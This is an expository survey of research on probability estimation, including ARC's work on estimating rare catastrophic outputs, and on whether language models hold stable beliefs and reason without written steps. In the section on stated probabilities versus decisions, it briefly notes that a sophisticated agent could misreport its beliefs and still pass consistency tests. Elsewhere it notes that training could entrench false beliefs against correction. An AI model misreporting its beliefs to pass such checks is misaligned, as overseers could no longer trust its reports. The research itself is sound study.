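In 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote the 2022 paper, adopted a standard that is easier to test. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from the problem of estimating how often an AI model will produce a catastrophic output. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10^−18, so estimating it by counting would take roughly 10^18 runs. Somebody who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

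The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that knowledge of a model's structure can always do at least as well as counting. If we average the outputs of 1/ε² random runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. The principle holds that for every type of model there is an estimator that takes the model's parameters and a short explanation of its structure and meets three conditions:

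- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the model.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance.
- It is "mechanistic", which means that it reasons from the model's structure and never assumes that unseen outputs resemble the ones it has seen.

Suppose a simple argument suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, unless the explanation included a reason why the other outputs should also be 1.

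The principle is too easy to satisfy as it stands, because the explanation could state the average. The Alignment Research Center therefore gives the model a second input, chosen at random, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over that input's possible values. A short explanation can't contain the answer for every value. The principle also requires only that a suitable explanation exist. In a more practical version, a second algorithm has to build the explanation while the model is being trained, using a similar amount of computation to the training.

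The first two conditions are easy to check, but the third is not. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that the organisation still has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The account also describes subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, which is close to what a credence for the lock agent was meant to be.

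### Results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks where each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The researchers choose the weights at random. An algorithm then has to estimate that particular network's average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

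The algorithm describes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the numbers depart from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly, and uses them to calculate approximate cumulants for the first layer, leaving out those above a chosen order. It continues layer by layer until it reaches the average output.

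For a network with n numbers in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² for a similar error. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, the required accuracy is high enough, and the functions between layers are polynomials. In experiments with 256 numbers per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

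The advantage was largest for rare events. In one test, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% of that probability. Sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than guessing zero, because the runs usually include no such event, and even one occurrence makes the estimate far too high.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has yet optimised them for real hardware. It also compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would leave these out. The problem also remains unsolved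 for very deep networks and for narrow ones.

Other results have the same limitation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling on two more problems, including counting the solutions of a random logical formula. On a third, the permanent of a random matrix, the methods still do worse than sampling. None of these problems involves anything learned, so the estimator needs no explanation of learned structure. The Alignment Research Center researcher writes that they do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case where structure matters. The results so far therefore support the principle for random networks but do not test it for trained networks, the ones whose failures people want to predict.

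The matching sampling principle is a standard for judging an estimate and does not require the estimator to have beliefs of any particular form. The algorithm for random networks has something like a belief state, a list of cumulants that records what it has computed about each layer.

### Could any efficient algorithm do better?

Random sampling is only one possible rival. In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed comparing an estimator with every efficient algorithm. Let f(x) be the correct answer to a question x, and suppose that for each size k there is a probability distribution over questions. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

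average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + δ(k),

where δ(k) is an allowance that shrinks towards zero at a specified rate as k grows.

An optimal estimator's errors must have no pattern that an efficient algorithm could use to reduce them. Suppose some efficiently computable quantity S, always between −1 and 1, is correlated with the error f − P, and the average of (f − P) × S is 0.1. Replacing P with P + 0.1 × S changes the average squared error by −2 × 0.1 × 0.1, plus at most 0.1², so it falls by at least 0.01. If such an improvement remained possible at every size, P would not be optimal. Error orthogonality is a similar requirement, but it covers only quantities that the estimator itself estimates.

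Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for certain classes of problem and share many properties with ordinary expected values. Their standard gives quite different results for two questions about large numbers. The first is whether a number is prime. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed in 2002 that a program can determine this in polynomial time, without finding the number's factors. An optimal estimator of primality therefore has to be almost always right, so a credence such as 0.70 is not good enough. The second question is whether the second-last digit of the smaller factor is even, when the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes. Nobody knows an efficient method that does noticeably better on this question than answering 0.5 every time.

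The definition does not apply directly to an agent with time for only ten divisions, because it constrains only what happens as questions grow without limit, and "polynomial time" may be far longer than ten seconds. We could adapt it by comparing the agent only with other methods that fit its budget. For the 16 numbers between 8,000 and 8,100 that ten divisions leave undecided, a credence of 0.70 has an average squared error of 0.215, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5. So 0.70 is better than 0.5, but to call it optimal we would have to show that no other method with the same budget has a lower error.

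Kosoy and Appel's approach only sets a standard. Any efficient algorithm that meets it counts as optimal, regardless of how it stores what it has learned or whether it could explain its answer.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

An estimate may also be poor because the data contain nothing the agent could have used. Claude Shannon's information theory measures unpredictability by entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome with the best possible code. An outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a computer picks a random 256-bit number, called a seed, and a fixed program expands it into a million bits. The entropy of the result is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole output. But an observer who would have to try 2^256 seeds to find the right one can't use this fact to predict the bits.

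Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information relative to an observer with a time limit T. They consider every program M that can both generate strings and calculate the probability of any given string within that limit. To describe data X with the help of M, we need the program itself and then a code for the data. The expected total length is

|M| + average of log₂(1/M(X)),

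where |M| is the length of the program in bits and M(X) is the probability it gives to the data. Let M* be the program that makes this total as small as possible. Its length, |M*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure an observer can learn. The second part of the description is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

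The million bits expanded from a seed look like coin flips if the program is a pseudorandom generator, which means that no polynomial-time test can tell its output from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time then faces almost the maximum entropy and has almost no structure to learn. The main idea takes three steps:

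1. No code can record truly random strings of n bits in fewer than n bits on average.
2. Suppose that a fast program could record the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits.
3. Somebody could then distinguish the output from random strings by checking how short the code is, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

A short, fixed calculation thus turns 256 bits into about a million, as far as this observer can tell. The proof assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

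The order of the data matters too. An observer who sees 83 and 97 can easily predict that their product is 8,051, but one who sees 8,051 first has to factor it to predict the other two numbers. Shannon's entropy is the same in either order, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy can differ if there are suitable functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

### Measuring structure with neural networks

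Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. As a network learns, it needs fewer bits to encode each new piece of data. The simpler method adds up the extra bits each piece took during training, compared with what the fully trained network would need, and uses the total as the amount of structure the network has learned. A slower but more rigorous method trains one network on data generated by another. The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

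One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Neural networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15 they soon learned to predict it perfectly, so the data contained little epiplexity or randomness. With rule 30 they learned nothing, and the result looked completely random. With rule 54 they kept improving slowly, which indicates high epiplexity and some randomness. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length does not determine how much a limited observer can learn from its results.

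Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the steps in between. The direct networks did better with little computation, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. An observer with less computing power may therefore need a longer description of the same data.

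Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on records of chess games. One version of the data gave the moves before the final position, and the other gave the position first. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict but raised its epiplexity. Networks trained on that version were better at judging which player was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. Among text, chess and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images looked random.

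For language models, the paper reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a method for selecting training data had improved performance on a range of tasks, and found that the selected data also had higher epiplexity. This is only a correlation, and the paper warns that a network may learn a great deal of structure that is useless for a particular task.

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy describe data, not beliefs, but the program M* used to define them could serve as a belief state. M* assigns coherent probabilities to all possible strings and can compute each probability within the time limit. However, it is the best program of its kind, and a real agent may never find it.

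The definition also needs a range of possible data, just as judging a credence needs a class of questions. For the single question "Is 8,051 prime?", the best program just has the answer "no" written into it. An agent that has done ten divisions cannot tell whether this program is right or an equally short one that says "yes".

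## Does one belief lie behind a language model's different answers?

The lock agent's designer decides where the agent stores its beliefs and can look them up. A large language model has no such store. It is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

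Suppose someone asks a model how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, and it answers "15%". In a separate conversation, it recommends a test for the same patient. The same network produces both answers, but it need not use the same estimate of the risk for each.

### What would count as a belief

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of mind that beliefs are whatever best predicts behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who summarise the view this way: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Physics might in principle predict everything a person does, but for people, unlike apples, beliefs and desires give a much shorter route to the same predictions.

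On this view, a system's overall pattern of behaviour determines what it believes. A belief needs no particular counterpart inside the system, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of a language agent (a program that uses a language model to choose its actions) whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Its later behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party.

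Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the network instead. They accept that many theories of belief do not require this, but the usual ways of measuring beliefs from behaviour work badly for language models. An experimenter can learn whether a person thinks A or B is more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if A is true and a dollar if B is true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which they cannot do with a brain.

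They would attribute beliefs to a model if it internally marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses these marks to decide what to write. They set four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the marks tend to match the facts.
- **Coherence:** the marks on related sentences fit together.
- **Uniformity:** the network marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
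- **Use:** the marks affect the model's output.

Some critics reject the idea that language models have beliefs, on the grounds that these models only predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans keep track of many truths because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go further and argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

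### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder put the interpretationist idea to a numerical test. They used nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and 500 cases in each of three domains:

- patients from a United States health survey, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease
- games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf
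- social science experiments, where the model has to predict which of two groups had the higher average result

For each case, the model was asked for 16 outputs. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model had to decide whether to screen the patient if the rule was to screen when the probability of disease was at least 20%, whether to screen if missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test, and whether to accept a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is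 positive when p is above 20%. An agent that maximises its expected score should therefore give the same answer to all three.

The researchers then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case that would predict all 16 outputs. If z could be related to the outputs in any way at all, this would be trivial, because its digits could encode the answers one after another. They therefore allowed only simple relationships. The stated probability scatters around z, with z as its average. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula amounts to

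odds of choosing "yes" = (odds of z / odds of c)^b,

where the odds of a number x are x/(1 − x), c is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b is a positive number that measures how sharply it switches. For example, if c is 0.2 and b is 2, the model says yes with probability 0.16 when z is 0.1, and with probability 0.88 when z is 0.4.

They estimated c, b and the other constants from about 80% of the cases and tested the result on the rest. In each test case, they worked out z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they predicted the reports from the decisions in the same way.

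For highly capable models, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, meaning that they correctly ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of cases with different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly followed a public ranking of the models' abilities. The highly capable models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z, while the less capable ones had only a weak, noisy tendency to say yes more often as z rose.

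Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number per case was enough. They tried adding a second, and separately tried more flexible curves, for all 27 combinations of model and domain, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the constants on two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted answers in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then left out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for less capable models lost much more accuracy. An observer therefore has to learn separately how a weak model answers each kind of question, but can use a strong model's answers about kidney patients to predict its answers about werewolves.

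The method also shows how contradictory answers can come from one belief. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% but declines a bet on it that pays two to one, which is worth taking at any probability above 33%. Several weaker models behaved somewhat like this and needed a higher value of z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. Their answers still rose and fell with z, as if they came from the same estimate expressed on different scales. In GPT-5.6 Terra these differences almost disappeared, and the model switched close to the points it had been told to use.

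### What a good fit establishes

For an interpretationist, these results are direct evidence of belief. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of the results and still deny that the models believe anything. A spreadsheet that computed a patient's risk from age and medical history, and compared it with whatever threshold it was given, would fit the formula perfectly. Someone who thinks belief requires an internal mark of truth would need separate evidence, since the experiment used only the models' outputs.

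A good fit does not show that z is accurate either, because a model that consistently overestimated the risk of kidney disease could be just as predictable. High concordance is also easier to achieve when the cases differ widely, since almost any method can distinguish a healthy young patient from an old one with diabetes.

The tests covered single decisions about events that either happen or do not. They also left out every case where the program could not read all 16 outputs, which made little difference for most models but removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases. Each z concerns one patient, player or experiment, so the fit does not show whether a model's beliefs about different matters agree with each other.

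### When decisions reveal more than the stated belief

If a model's stated probability reliably measured its belief, there would be no need to ask it 16 questions. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, the stated probability alone improved predictions over guessing by more than 90% as much as the other answers did together.

An earlier study by an overlapping team, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found a gap between the probabilities that models state and the decisions they make. It tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task used 200 patients, with five repetitions. The study asked each model for the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another asked it to diagnose the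 condition, rule it out or defer.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about them, the condition should be equally common among the patients it diagnoses and those it does not. If half of the diagnosed patients have the condition but only a fifth of the others do, the diagnoses must depend on information that the stated probability leaves out.

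All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the stated probability left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was actually ill, first from that probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by about 15% for Llama, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both DeepSeek and GPT-5 with high reasoning. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the range of uncertainty around the average reduction included zero. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%.

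They also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated this condition, and the other six results were compatible with either no change or a rise.

These findings do not rule out a single belief. If each answer is a noisy reading of the same z, a decision adds information just as a second thermometer would. When Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using z estimated from all 16 outputs, the decisions of highly capable models revealed little more about the true outcome. A single stated probability may therefore be a slightly poor measurement of a belief that the model acts on. However, Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass such tests.

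### A secret that changes during a game

The evidence is much less favourable when a model has to keep something in mind without writing it down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. A model had to secretly choose one of ten numbers or ten named things, then answer yes-or-no questions from another model. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so the question did not affect the game.

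The table gives the average percentage of turns on which the reported choice changed:

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | not tested | 23 | not tested |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 29 | 11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38 | 54 | 38 | 27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 71 | 12 | 33 |

In every setting with a reported figure, the model's choice changed at least once in 94% or more of the games. The other player often could not see the changes. In one illustrative example, a model switches from an Arctic bear to a panda, and all its answers are true of both. DeepSeek contradicted itself less often when it reasoned, even though its secret number changed more often.

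Perhaps the model never chose a secret item, and just named one that fitted the conversation whenever anyone asked. That would produce the same results. The choices became stable when the researchers put the chosen item in the text. Training can also make the choices more stable. When Luo and colleagues penalised a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, for departing from its first reported choice, the rate of change fell from 37% to 14% of turns, although 95% of games still contained at least one change.

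The game tests whether a model can keep a private commitment, which is different from believing a fact about the world. Training may have given a model a lasting tendency to say that Paris is in France, but the model can't have learned from training which of ten numbers it picked a minute ago. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Answers that change with the context

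Beliefs about facts can change too. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Asked for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, the model always answered Marcelo Viana until the context showed several other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

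That fall comes from a pilot study of one model. The main tests used four models and mostly produced smaller drops. They also compared facts that the models knew in different ways. For each of 2,000 facts, the researchers wrote about eight related questions, for instance about the same person's career. They scored each fact by multiplying the model's success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related ones. If a model always answers the main question correctly, and its success rates on four related questions are 100%, 100%, 50% and 50%, the fact scores 1 × (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.71.

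Among facts the models had always answered correctly, those with high scores held up better when other agents applied pressure. The table compares the top and bottom 35% of these facts:

| Model | Fall in accuracy, high scores | Fall in accuracy, low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

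Writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, did not reliably help. With it, the fall for Qwen2.5's low-scoring facts grew from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually made the fall smaller. Larger versions of Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same gap between high-scoring and low-scoring facts.

A model may have had a belief even if its answer changed. If several apparently independent people disagree with you about a vice-president, it may be reasonable to change your mind. Some of the misleading contexts contained direct testimony, but others contained only true statements about the wrong person, which are a poor reason to change an answer.

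Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, avoid this difficulty by adding irrelevant text to the question, such as a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, collecting 30 answers to each question with the added text and 30 without it. Answers that stayed the same were more likely to be correct. Ranking answers by this consistency put a correct answer above an incorrect one about 92% of the time on the arithmetic benchmark, compared with 86% for repeating the same question. On high-school statistics the figures were only 60% and 58%. Across these and ten further models, newer models tended to give more consistent answers on the statistics benchmark, the only one for which the paper shows this trend.

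### Facts added by later training

Developers can also train a finished model on new facts. Xu and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Slocum and colleagues (2025), that indicate beliefs added this way are generally more brittle than those from the original training.

Their own experiment gives an idea of how large the problem is. They used three methods to teach Qwen2.5-32B 100 true facts that it had failed to answer questions about. Training on reworded versions of each fact raised its accuracy from about 5% to 92%, but its accuracy averaged only 31% under pressure from other agents and misleading sources. Training on questions drawn from supporting evidence gave 85% without pressure and 33% with it. The third method took the model trained on reworded facts and trained it further to give the same answers when related or irrelevant text came first. That model reached 93% without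 pressure and 61% with it.

A correct answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that training has implanted a belief. Firmly held beliefs are not always desirable, though, because someone could use the same training to protect a false belief from correction, as Xu and colleagues warn.

### Measuring stability inside the network

A belief may be unstable because of what else the model finds plausible. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

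To measure this, they used a probe, a small separate program that tries to read information from the network's internal numbers. They trained it on statements labelled true, false or neither, with the last group describing invented things such as the city of "Norminsk". The probe sorts statements into those the model believes, disbelieves or leaves open. To find the stability of a belief P, the researchers paired it with every other statement x that the model did not disbelieve, and ran the probe on "Given x, P". Stability is the share of these pairs in which the probability of P stays above the lowest probability of any belief in the set.

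They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

The researchers then matched beliefs with similar probabilities but different stabilities, and challenged the model about each of them three times, as a disagreeing user might. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The effect was weak, with a typical difference of one to three percentage points per challenge and a clearly positive result in only 11 combinations.

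It is also uncertain whether the probe measures the model's beliefs. Yamin and colleagues object that such probes are trained on labels supplied by people, which add information from outside the model. A probe might find a pattern that distinguishes true sentences from false ones even if the model never uses that pattern when it produces text. The challenge experiment gives some evidence that the model does use it. But Dies and colleagues found that the numerical values depend on the choice of probe and the method of estimating the conditional probabilities, so the ranking of beliefs is more dependable than a figure such as 0.88.

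### Model, conversation or persona?

Some of this instability may come from attributing the belief to the wrong thing. "The model" can mean the trained network, which is the same in every conversation, or an instance, which is the network together with the text of one conversation. Philosophers have also proposed personas, the characters that a network can adopt, as possible holders of beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder compared the first two using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five separate times, asking for a probability each time. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case. If the belief belonged only to the trained network, they would have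 accounted for none of it.

In a further test, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and collected all 16 outputs after each. They could usually predict some of a model's answers from answers it gave after different reasoning about the same case, so instances of one network tend to have similar beliefs. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

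The lock agent would behave the same way. If one copy has tried the primes up to 29 and another has started with 83, the first should have a credence of 0.70 that 8,051 is prime and the second a credence of 0. The copies have the same program and axioms but have done different work. Asking for "the agent's" credence makes sense only after we say which copy we mean and how far it has got. The text a language model has written so far similarly affects its answer, except that a different piece of reasoning may be no better than the one it replaces.

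A language model's answers can also vary with the persona it adopts. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) considers a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a network has to predict what else an author with this odd opinion would believe. Its next sentences then reflect that hypothetical author's beliefs, and in another conversation they may reflect the beliefs of an author who disagrees. The network resembles an agent with fragmented beliefs, where the persona determines which fragment is active.

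The branching experiment did not vary the persona, but researchers could use the same method to do so, giving a network the same cases in several roles and estimating z separately in each. If answers in one role predicted answers in another as well as they predicted further answers in the same role, they would not need to assign beliefs to personas.

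## What can a language model infer from facts it already holds?

The lock agent had to finish its divisions before it could act on what its beliefs implied. A language model may also hold the facts it needs to reach a conclusion without drawing it. To see how much a model can infer without writing anything down, researchers can compare the answers it gives immediately with those it gives after writing out its reasoning.

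### How writing adds steps

Most language models are transformers, neural networks made of stacked layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the text, updates it using the lists for earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. A model with 32 layers therefore does 32 rounds of updates before it produces a token. A longer text gives each layer more to process but adds no layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes one pass through the network a wide but shallow computation.

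A chain of thought adds computational depth because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes 100 tokens before its answer, information can pass through all of its layers 100 more times.

A computation's depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence. None of the lock agent's 23 divisions depends on the result of another, so a wide enough network could do them all at once. Tracking five cups as somebody swaps them is harder, because the effect of each swap depends on the earlier ones, and the depth required appears to grow with the number of swaps.

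Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it may write before answering. In their table of results, n is the length of the input:

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
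| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. In the cups example, the states are the 120 possible arrangements. A transformer can imitate the machine by writing down the current arrangement, looking up the next swap, and writing the new arrangement. This takes about one token per swap.

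These results assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's result about what transformers can do with written steps also assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens) and a slightly generalised version of a standard scaling operation. The claim that a transformer cannot follow the cups without written steps depends on an unproved but widely believed conjecture about TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Li and colleagues for networks whose numbers have finite precision.

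The upper limits apply to every transformer that fits these assumptions, regardless of its training. The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not produce them. The limits concern what happens as inputs grow indefinitely, so they do not determine whether a particular model can follow 20 swaps in one pass.

He and colleagues tested small transformers on a problem like the cups, with 60 possible rearrangements of five objects and lists of 8 to 128 moves. Models that had learned to write the running result solved lists of every length, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased that text before the answer. Models that wrote no steps could solve only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones.

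The researchers also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the text did. Nobody knows how many of these problems the models could solve in one pass, so some of the loss may have occurred only because the models had learned to rely on their text.

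### Two facts and one question

Language models fail at some inferences that need very few steps. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt gave the description first, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reported that the problem remained after training on trillions of tokens. They reduced it by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact.

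Other experiments require a model to combine two facts. Suppose it has learned that Anna's partner is Boris and that Boris was born in Chile. In a two-hop test, a researcher asks about each fact separately and then asks where Anna's partner was born. Each fact is a hop, and Boris is the bridge between them. If the model first writes that Anna's partner is Boris, it can retrieve his birthplace in a later pass. Otherwise it has to retrieve both Boris and his birthplace in one pass.

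Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022 for the failures they found in GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of examples where a model gets both facts right but their combination wrong, and confirms that the gap persists in newer models.

A correct answer may also come from a shortcut. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may have seen her name near "United States" often enough to guess. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used invented facts to exclude shortcuts. Models including Llama 3 8B and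 GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was real.

### Results by model and number of hops

Small models are still much better at recalling single facts than at combining them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. Together they correctly answered 119 of 120 questions about single facts, but only 35 of 60 about combinations. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. They had apparently stopped after finding the first fact. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that in up to 18% of cases, models answered both parts correctly but missed the combination.

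In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 967 four-hop questions. One asks which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-member committees seven candidates can form. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate 35, and choose Fine Gael from four parties. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

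| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

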